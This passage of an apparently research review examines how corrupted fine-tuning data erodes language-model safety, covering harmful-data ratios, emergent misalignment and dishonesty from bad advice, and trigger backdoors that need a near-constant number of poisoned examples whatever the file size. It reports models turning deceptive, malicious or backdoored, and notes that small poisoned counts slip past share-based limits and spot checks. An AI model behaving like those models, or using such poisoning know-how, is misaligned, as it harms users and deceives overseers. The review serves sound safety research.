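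Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but their proof covers only early training and assumes that the training path bends in a direction that harms alignment. They confirmed that a few directions dominate F, but measuring the bend would have taken too much computation. The degradation also varied by model in their experiments. Llama 3.2 3B with an adapter showed none after training on 100 GSM8K problems, scoring 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 1.11 before. Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after training on the same kind of data.

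A second line of research concerns the data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argue that safety training wears off faster when its examples resemble the later task. They aligned copies of Llama 2 on safety examples that were similar to the task data, dissimilar to it, or randomly chosen, then fine-tuned each copy on that task. The largest gap was in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise chats, which had a harm rate of 80.3% when aligned on the similar set and 70.0% when aligned on the dissimilar one.

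Similarity looks more like a contributing factor than the cause. With 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca took the 7-billion-parameter model from about 7% to 44.7% when the safety data were similar to Alpaca and to 39.7% when they were dissimilar. Fine-tuning added more than 30 points in both cases, while similarity added five. The ordering also isn't fully consistent, since the random set did worse than the similar one with 1,000 safety examples.

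Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found weak evidence of the opposite. Of three instruction sets, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset, yet Llama 2 7B Chat had an attack success rate of 0.0% after fine-tuning on 15,000 ORCA examples, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. This doesn't refute Hsiung and colleagues, because all three similarities were tiny and the public dataset may not resemble the data Meta used, but it does make similarity hard to use as a warning sign.

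A few unusual examples may do the harm. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) argues this and reports that harm peaked with around 50 to 100 selected Dolly examples, then declined as the selection grew to include less relevant ones. Guo and colleagues tested a related idea by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. On the model with 256 safety examples, attack success was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for a random 100. Filtering out the worst examples would therefore help, but more than half the harmful requests still succeeded.

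Fine-tuning might break alignment by removing a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to make that distinction in each original model. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

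The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat formatting, just before the model starts to answer. The gap between harmful and harmless requests at this position shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, and to 87% in the others. The weakened models still represented the harm in a request but refused less. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, which made them easier for the probe to separate. On unfamiliar sources, the probe kept a median of 84% of its separation at the request in the weakened models, a less clear-cut result but still far more than at the later position.

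Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. After the 100-example run, training on just 10 safety examples returned attack success to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what harm is. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut the rate sharply without any training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space without erasing it.

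Researchers agree less about where the failure happens. Guo and colleagues place it in the final layers, because copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it would carry over nearly all the difference wherever the change began. Cao and colleagues saw the change by the middle layers in five of their eight models, so the late-layer account seems at best incomplete.

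These explanations are partly compatible. Curvature might determine the direction in which the weights move, the choice of data might determine how far they move, and this movement might break a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. But none of the explanations yet lets a provider predict how much a new fine-tuning file will reduce a model's safety.

### How much the training recipe matters

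Kim and colleagues reply that the loss of safety researchers have blamed on clean data comes largely from poor training choices. When fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, they reduced its attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update, and the model stayed about as useful. Using a running average of the weights over training, which keeps the result closer to the original model, lowered the rate to about 3%. Qi and colleagues had also found in 2023 that high learning rates and small batches tended to make safety worse.

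This criticism applies to the most dramatic results. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues describe as aggressive for Llama 2. But Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instruction data at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the recommended rate for Llama 2, and even at this lower rate it complied with between 53.5% and 84.4% of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues count an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, which is a cruder test than a judge model, so their 5% might be higher by another measure.

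Stopping training early may be a mistake too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models for five passes and found that harm usually rose in the first pass or two and then fell. In both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to its starting level. The researchers don't know why. Kim and colleagues also saw attack success fall from 15.56% to 8.56% over longer training, once they had reduced the learning rate.

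Some answers counted as harmful are harmless. After Qwen3 4B learned to answer science questions with a single letter, it often answered harmful requests the same way, and the judge model flagged many of these answers as unsafe. Its measured harm rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7%. Anyone who reads the answers can spot these errors, but an automated tolerance curve would include them without warning.

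The prompt template, the fixed wording around each user message, matters as well. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, with different templates. With a plain template in both training and testing, fine-tuning raised attack success on a set of direct harmful requests from 2.75% to 11.00%. With a safety instruction in both, attack success rose from 0% to 18.08%, so training with the instruction seems to have taught the model to ignore it. Adding the instruction only for testing kept attack success at 1.08%. Accuracy on the maths problems was still 30%, compared with 33% for the plain template throughout.

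This fix is easy to apply and worth considering for any customer who controls the final prompt, but it seems to cover up some of the damage instead of preventing it. When Lyu and colleagues attacked the same model with strings of text optimised to defeat refusals, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time even with the safety instruction in place, compared with 2% before fine-tuning.

Changing the type of training may help more. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that models keep their guardrails under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. This method is better suited to teaching mathematics and code than to teaching a support assistant's tone.

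Recipe, template and dataset together seem to account for much of the loss from clean data, and in favourable cases for nearly all of it. The 67% figure is at or near the upper bound of what a careful customer should expect. But a provider has to establish the first premise for each combination of model, data and procedure, and can't assume it from a good result elsewhere.

### Tolerance when the curve starts above zero

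If clean fine-tuning already takes the harm rate to τ or above, the definition gives ε* = 0. That is the right answer for a customer deciding whether to release the model, because no amount of data cleaning will make it acceptable. It does not measure the additional harm that corrupted data would cause.

An alternative definition counts only the harm added by the corrupted data. If H(0) is the harm rate after the same procedure on a fully clean file of the same size, the breakdown point is the smallest ε at which some Q in 𝒬 makes H(ε, Q) − H(0) at least δ. In Ham and colleagues' runs, making 10% of the data harmful raised the harm rate by 42.2 percentage points, so with δ = 20 points this version of the breakdown point is at most 10%.

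Judging models by the excess alone would give the worst training recipe the best score. A model with a 67% harm rate on clean data can get at most 33 points worse, so with δ = 40 points it can never break down. Any report of a tolerated share therefore needs both the clean harm rate and the rise above it, and a provider should reduce the clean harm rate first.

The margin τ − H(0) is the amount of harm that corruption can add before the model fails. It can be small, such as 5 points when the clean harm rate is 5% and the limit is 10%. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tune with three random seeds, the highest and lowest harm rates differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26. A customer who trains once on a clean file and once on a slightly corrupted one could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the bad data, or miss a real effect because of it.

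## Harmful and incorrect examples: how misbehaviour rises with their share

The share of corrupted data a model can tolerate depends on the kind of corruption, so a single figure for all kinds isn't useful. In one experiment, adding about 1% bad medical advice to ordinary instructions made a model noticeably less honest. In another, GPT-4o gave no malicious answers after fine-tuning on a file in which 90% of the code was faulty. Researchers have also tested openly harmful answers and garbled text at several shares. None of these four kinds of corruption needs a trigger.

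### Harmful answers in an ordinary task

Qi and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 by fine-tuning models on only harmful examples. Ten examples raised the harm rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%, while 50 raised it to 80.3% and 100 to 80.0%. The harm rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples and to 91.8% with 100. These runs show that a few dozen harmful examples can cause nearly all the damage, but they don't show how the harm rate changes with the share of harmful data, because that share was always 100%.

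Later researchers mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls the share of harmful examples the harmful ratio and reports that harm in Llama 2 7B rises with it. Several groups now use a similar set-up. They fine-tune on about 1,000 examples, most from a task such as GSM8K and the rest harmful BeaverTails requests with compliant answers, and use Beaver-Dam-7B to judge the model's outputs.

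The fullest of these curves comes from the undefended runs by Ham and colleagues on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The harm rate rose from 33.0% with clean data to 75.2% at ε = 10%, 79.1% at 30%, 80.7% at 50% and 81.0% at 100%, so nearly nine-tenths of the total rise came in the first 10%. Replacing the maths problems with sentiment or news classification made little difference, with harm rates of 79.4% and 78.2% at ε = 10%. The choice of model mattered more, as Google's Gemma 2 9B reached only 59.1%. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports harm rates of 67.8% to 74.2% for Llama 3.1 8B at 10%, depending on the task.

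*Beyond Average Safety* reports a more gradual rise in harm for Qwen 3.5 4B, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The model's harm rate was 35.0% before this fine-tuning, 42.5% with 5% harmful data, 43.7% with 10%, 51.6% with 25% and 54.6% with 50%. The comparison didn't include a fully clean file, so part of the rise to 42.5% may come from fine-tuning itself. Results also varied by about 4 points between seeds, which makes the 5% and 10% figures indistinguishable.

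With the limit τ set at 50%, Ham and colleagues' curve crosses it below 10% corrupted data, while the Qwen curve crosses it between 10% and 25%. One possible reason is that the Qwen model was first trained on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. But the same preparation raised the measured harm rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.3% to 78.6%, so it is unclear how much Beaver-Dam-7B's scores reflect real danger.

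Ham and colleagues' curve probably plateaus early because the harmful requests have so little in common with the rest of the file. In a file of 900 maths problems and 100 harmful requests, every harmful request is paired with a compliant answer, and none of the maths problems includes a refusal. At any ε above zero, then, 100% of the examples of how to respond to harmful requests are corrupted. A larger ε only adds more examples of the same behaviour, which the model may already have learned from the first hundred.

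A customer who checks only accuracy on the fine-tuning task would notice almost no change. Ham and colleagues' model solved 70.6% of the maths problems after clean fine-tuning and 67.3% when half the fine-tuning data was harmful. The Qwen model's accuracy on its sentiment task stayed between 97% and 99% at every share of corrupted data.

### Wrong advice and insecure code

Models with emergent misalignment give harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from complying with harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice until it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but they saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. A customer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

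At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and on insecure code. They asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every wrong dataset caused misalignment, while its correct counterpart did not. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning, so the effect can't just be a loss of refusals.

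The researchers looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Amplifying a malicious one lowers the loss on bad examples by making wrong answers more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely to appear.

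Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice, but not until 75% for insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller fractions.

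### The GPT-4o ratio study

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong data more systematically. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run from coding, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. The errors were obvious in some runs and subtle in others, except in coding, where they were always obvious. They ran each of the 35 combinations with three seeds.

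A judge model scored answers to general moral questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5.

| Wrong answers in the file | 10% to 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious errors | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Finance, subtle errors | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious errors | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Law, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
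| Code, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's table for health repeats the finance figures, including the row labels, so it provides no separate health results.

Answers within each subject got worse at a lower share of wrong data. On 100 finance questions, the model trained on obvious errors gave 72 dangerous answers when 90% of its data was wrong, 51 at 75%, 10 at 50% and none at 25% or 10%. Health and law followed a similar pattern. In coding, 49% of answers were poor or dangerous when 90% of the data was wrong. That fell to 10% of answers with half the data wrong and 3% with a tenth wrong, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o.

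The paper's results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant for both performance and moral alignment, but its conclusion calls the tolerable level of noise "shockingly low" and describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%. The figures support the results section. The writers may have confused 10% to 25% *correct* data, where performance does collapse, with 10% to 25% *incorrect* data.

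The conclusion has some support if only excellent answers count. The original GPT-4o gave 89 excellent finance answers, while the model trained on 10% obvious errors gave 16 excellent and 83 good ones. But the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on fully correct data. The 100% correct point on their graphs is the original GPT-4o, so the drop may come from the style of the training answers and have little to do with the errors.

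### Bad advice among unrelated examples

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found effects at much smaller shares. They added bad medical advice to about 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca and measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. One of their mixes had one bad example per hundred clean ones, which is almost exactly the make-up of the firm's file with 100 corrupted examples in 10,000. This mix cut the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B by 25% relative to the original model, and by more than 30% relative to a model fine-tuned on the clean instructions alone. The score of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 8%.

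*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty when 1% to 5% of samples are misaligned, and weaker effects at lower shares. Hu and colleagues divide the bad examples by the clean ones, not by the whole file, so their higher ratios need converting. Their 50% is a contamination share of about 33%.

The results on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, were much less clear. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after clean fine-tuning, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs around 30% bad data before it becomes clearly deceptive. But judging from the percentages, each rate seems to be based on about 180 answers. The difference between two runs would then have a standard error of about 4.6 points, nearly as large as the gap between 25.7% and 30.6%, so chance could easily produce such a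 threshold.

The share on MASK is low compared with the 25% to 90% it took to produce moral misbehaviour in GPT-4o. Some of the difference must come from the models and tests, but the clean data may matter too. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question, so the model saw correct health answers alongside the wrong ones. In Hu and colleagues' files, most of the clean instructions were unrelated to medicine and did little to counter the bad advice. The BeaverTails files are similar, since their maths problems don't counter what the model learns about harmful requests.

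### Garbled and irrelevant answers in small models

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, compared four ways of corrupting the answers in the same clean data: reversing an answer's letters, reversing its words, swapping it for the answer to another question, and having a larger model write one that contradicted the request. They fine-tuned 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 examples, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers altered. They tested the models on 2,018 ordinary questions, so the study measures competence and provides little evidence about safety.

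Accuracy fell very differently across the four types of corruption. With reversed letters, average accuracy was already close to zero when 25% of the examples were corrupted. With reversed words, it was about 45% at that share and fell further at higher shares. Contradictory answers left accuracy at around 25% even at high shares, while irrelevant answers reduced it gradually, from about 80% to zero when every answer was irrelevant. Larger models learned to contradict requests more readily than smaller ones, which the researchers call a capability curse.

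The grading method could explain some of the collapse with reversed letters. The researchers reversed each answer back before grading, so a normal answer would have turned into gibberish and counted as wrong. They report that nearly all answers were reversed when 25% of the training answers were, which would rule this out. But that is far more than the quarter expected if the model merely copied the mixture. They ran no tests below 25%, so the point where the collapse began is unknown.

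### Bad examples are unequal

Some examples of the same kind of corruption do far more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice contributed to emergent misalignment in OLMo 3 7B, then checked the estimates by retraining on selected subsets. Training on the full set produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. One subset of 295 examples (5%) produced a rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced 20%.

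All these files were 100% bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much clean data would offset each selection. But it shows that two files with the same share of bad advice, number of examples and subject can differ threefold in the harm they cause. The WildGuard classifier rated all the examples as harmful, but its scores only partly predicted which had the most influence, so scanning for harmful content doesn't fully solve the problem. The most influential examples also varied from model to model.

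Most researchers who measure tolerance curves pick corrupted examples at random from a pool. This tends to overstate the breakdown point, which depends on the worst corruption available. For a firm with careless contractors, though, a random sample is a more realistic guide than the worst case.

The number of topics the bad data covers may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a fixed amount of bad data had a stronger effect when spread over more topics than when concentrated in a few. If this holds beyond the one model tested, a hundred errors on many different topics in a support assistant's data would be worse than a hundred errors about refunds.

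### The effect of response length

Rao and colleagues question how robust emergent misalignment is, especially how easily it reverses. They trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Risky advice misaligned the model, as in earlier work. Only 40 safe examples then lowered the misalignment rate sharply, and further risky advice did not raise it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, and the apparently quick and lasting recovery largely disappeared.

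This makes a similar finding from Wang and colleagues less reassuring. They almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Length may not explain that result, but anyone hoping to repair a model with a few clean examples should check whether it does.

Answer length could also distort a tolerance curve. The usual loss adds up a term for every token, so long answers count for more than short ones. If a quarter of the examples are wrong and the correct answers are three times as long, the wrong answers supply only 10% of the tokens. A model might then seem to tolerate 25% corruption when it has withstood only 10%. Rao and colleagues didn't vary the share, so they haven't shown that this happened in any published curve. Reporting the share of tokens alongside the share of examples would easily show whether it did.

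### Threshold or smooth rise

The table lists the experiments that varied the share, along with Lu and colleagues' results at 10%. The last column gives the lowest share at which harm was visible, which in several cases is just the lowest share the researchers tried.

| Study | Model | N | Corruption and the rest of the file | Test | Share at which harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,000 | Harmful answers among maths problems | Harmful requests | 10%, the lowest tried |
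| *Beyond Average Safety* | Qwen 3.5 4B | 1,000 | Harmful answers among sentiment examples | Harmful requests | 5%, the lowest tried, with no clean run |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 700 to 1,000 | Harmful answers among four ordinary tasks | Harmful requests | Already high at 10% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | About 10,000 | Bad medical advice among general instructions | Honesty under pressure | About 1% |
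| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Subtly wrong health advice among correct advice | 44 questions on misalignment | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Insecure code among secure code | 44 questions on misalignment | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Wrong finance or legal advice among correct advice | Moral questions | 75%, or 90% for subtle legal errors |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Faulty code among correct code | Moral questions | None up to 90% |
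| Scaria and colleagues | 23 small models | 11,265 | Garbled, irrelevant or contradictory answers among correct ones | Accuracy on ordinary questions | 25%, the lowest tried |

Several of these curves appear to have a threshold, but this could be because too few fractions were tested. Ouyang and colleagues tested none between 50% and 75% or between 75% and 90%. A score of zero also doesn't rule out misbehaviour. Ouyang and colleagues' rate of 2.3% matches one bad answer in 44, the number of questions in Wang and colleagues' set. If each figure is based on 44 answers, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%.

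In the finance results with obvious errors, the rate of evil answers could have risen smoothly even though the test found none at a 50% share. The odds of a wrong training answer triple at each step, from 1 to 1 at a share of 50% to 3 to 1 at 75% and 9 to 1 at 90%. Between 75% and 90%, the odds of an evil answer rose by a factor of about 2.8. If they had risen by the same factor between 50% and 75%, the rate at 50% would be 3.7%, and a test of 44 questions would find no evil answers about one time in five.

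Ouyang and colleagues also ran their tests at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable output. At that setting, a model that simply copied the mix of answers it had seen would always answer correctly with 40% wrong data and always answer wrongly with 60%, even though its underlying probabilities had shifted only gradually. Choosing the most probable answer works like a majority vote, which breaks down at one half, much as the median does. This may partly explain the turning point that the paper reports at 50% correct data. Sampling several answers at a higher temperature would reveal the gradual change.

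Scoring cutoffs can also make a gradual rise in misalignment look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a fall in alignment from 90 to 35 would not be counted. They cite earlier work arguing that apparently sudden abilities in language models become smooth under continuous measures, but add that alignment has no well-calibrated continuous measure yet.

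Other evidence also favours a gradual change. The toxic persona feature responded at 5% bad data, well below the share at which Wang and colleagues' behavioural score moved. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually grows logarithmically as the training loss falls. This result concerns how well the model has learned the bad data, not the data's share, but if learning has a gradual effect, a sudden switch as the share rises would be surprising.

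Some thresholds may still be real. With subtle legal errors, the misbehaviour rate rose from zero at a 75% share to 46.5% at 90%, a jump too large for a small test alone to explain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour on some questions appears abruptly or peaks at a middling share, although the overall rate under a coding prompt rises steadily.

A smooth rise seems more likely than a common threshold, but its position and steepness depend so heavily on the kind of corruption that the second premise fails. A firm that knows only that 5% of its data is bad can't tell whether to expect a harmless model or an unsafe one. Better measurements would help most below 10%, where the harmful-answer curves rise fastest and the corrupted share of real files is more likely to fall. Telling a harm rate of 2% from one of 5% would take about 600 independent answers at each share of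 bad data, and several training runs to average out the differences between seeds.

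## Backdoors: the number of corrupted examples against their share

Most of the experiments so far kept the fine-tuning dataset at one size, so the number of corrupted examples rose with their share, and the results can't show which of the two causes the damage. The third premise behind a single tolerated fraction is that the share causes it. Researchers have tested this premise most thoroughly with backdoors, where it looks false.

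### A fixed number of documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

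The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 corrupted documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 never produced a working backdoor.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents failed to install a backdoor in the smallest model, even though they made up about 0.0014% of its data, nearly nine times the share that worked in the largest model.

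Model size grew along with the data, though. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this, but they cover only a fourfold range.

A second set of experiments used a single open model, Pythia 6.9B. The researchers resumed its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The corrupted share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended almost entirely on how many corrupted examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made no difference. Four fully corrupted batches produced a strong backdoor whether the model had already seen 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

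### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

A fine-tuning customer also starts from a model of fixed size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack success rate for a given number of corrupted examples barely changed. A formula that they fitted to the results shows how little the file size mattered:

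attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · N^(−0.86^*m*),

where N is the size of the file and *m* the number of corrupted examples. As *m* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at 86%. Solving for a success rate of 50% gives about 17 corrupted examples when N is 1,000 and about 20 when N is 100,000. A hundredfold larger file raises the required number by roughly three, whatever success rate one picks.

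In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 corrupted examples, whether the fine-tuning file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest file and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The formula fitted to this experiment predicts 32 to 37 examples, well below the observed range, so the formulas describe the trend better than the exact number. The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

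Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found much the same with a different backdoor. In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the attack's success rate rose sharply at around 50 corrupted examples and then levelled off, largely regardless of whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

### Why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

Each training step follows an average over a batch, so one might expect clean examples to drown out the corrupted ones. Within a single step they do. If a share ε of the file is corrupted, corrupted examples carry a weight of about ε in the average. But one pass through the file takes N/B steps with batches of B, so their total weight over the pass is

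ε · N/B = *m*/B,

and N drops out. Extra clean data weakens the corrupted push at each step and adds steps in exact proportion.

This calculation doesn't account for how gradients change as the model learns. It also assumes that the clean examples don't counteract the corrupted ones, which is roughly true for a backdoor because none of the clean examples contains the trigger.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor's success depends, more precisely, on the number of successive gradient steps that include corrupted data. In their Pythia runs, the model needed more corrupted examples in total to learn the backdoor when half of a batch was corrupted than when a tenth was. One possible reason is that common optimisers rescale the average gradient, so a step with five times as many corrupted examples doesn't move the weights five times as far.

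At the low shares likely in real files, the two accounts predict nearly the same thing. Suppose 100 corrupted examples are shuffled into batches of 32. At least one of them appears in about 98 of the 3,125 steps for a file of 100,000 examples, about 86 of 313 for a file of 10,000, and about 30 of 31 for a file of 1,000. If only the number of steps with corrupted examples mattered, the smallest file would clearly be the safest of the three. The fine-tuning results do not show this, so the hypothesis needs more testing, as the researchers say.

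The argument concerns the corrupted examples that the model sees during training, so the number in the file would stop mattering if the amount of training were fixed. A provider that always trains for 100 steps of 32 examples, however large the file, shows the model 3,200 examples. About 32 of them are corrupted if ε is 1% and about three if ε is 0.1%, so the share matters again, although the customer pays for data that the model never sees. With several passes over the file, the model sees each corrupted example repeatedly. Souly and colleagues used a single pass in their fine-tuning runs, so their results don't show whether 25 examples seen twice have as much effect as 50 seen once.

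### A tolerated share that shrinks with the file

Let *m*₀ be the number of corrupted examples that is enough to push the harm rate past τ, on a test that includes the trigger. If *m*₀ is the same for every N, then

ε* ≤ *m*₀/N,

which goes to zero as the file grows. With *m*₀ = 50, the breakdown point is at most 5% for a file of 1,000, 0.5% for 10,000 and 0.05% for 100,000. The mean behaves in the same way, with a breakdown point of 1/N. The conclusion doesn't need *m*₀ to be exactly constant. Souly and colleagues' fitted formulas have it growing like log log N, and the share would still vanish if it grew as fast as the square root of N.

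A provider that tested files of 1,000 examples might find that 1% corruption, or ten examples, does no harm. If it then advertised 1% as safe, a customer could submit 100,000 examples with 1,000 corrupted ones and stay within the limit, despite having twenty times the number needed for a backdoor.

Corrupted examples are also harder to find in larger files. If an employee checks 100 random examples and can recognise a corrupted one on sight, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 is over 99% in a file of 1,000. It is about 40% in a file of 10,000 and 5% in a file of 100,000, though the backdoor works about equally well in all three.

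### How far the result reaches

In the Llama experiments, the researchers added one refusal of a harmful request for each corrupted example, so a run with 50 corrupted examples had 50 refusals whether the file held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions. The experiments show that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but leave open whether thousands of extra refusals would. Tan and colleagues matched refusals in the same way, so their results don't answer that question either.

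The German-switching experiment partly fills the gap. Its clean examples were all questions answered in English, so the examples of normal behaviour grew a hundredfold, yet the number of corrupted examples needed hardly changed. However, answering in English is not a safety behaviour, and a direct test with more refusals would be easy to run.

Both of Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors were simple, and harder behaviours take far more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3 4B to implant a more complex behaviour for a tool-using agent. Each run used 25 to 3,181 corrupted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 corrupted examples, even when they made up 49% of the file. Successful backdoors were common from about 1,000 corrupted examples upward. Grouping the runs by the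 corrupted share of the data showed no steady trend.

So the count still predicted success better than the share, but *m*₀ was about twenty times higher than for a simple backdoor. If *m*₀ stays at 1,000 for larger files, the breakdown point is at most 10% for a file of 10,000 examples and 1% for a file of 100,000. The study varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it gives weak support for this extrapolation. Chance also largely determined the outcome near the threshold. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with nearly the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A provider that fine-tunes once and finds no backdoor therefore has little evidence that another run on the same file wouldn't produce one.

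The hardest case so far is an agent backdoor that has to survive a full course of clean training after pretraining. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one with a rare trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model. The final agent carried out the planted action on 20.0% of test prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was corrupted. The rate was 0.8% at a corrupted share of 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. These figures count a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded, and each comes from a single run, so the order of the last two is probably noise. Because the corpus size never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of count from that of share. It does show that a few hundred corrupted documents are not enough for every backdoor.

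Later clean training weakens simple backdoors too. When Souly and colleagues put all the corrupted examples and matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster, and about 100 of them cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. *m*₀ is likely higher than these experiments suggest for a provider that always finishes with its own clean stage.

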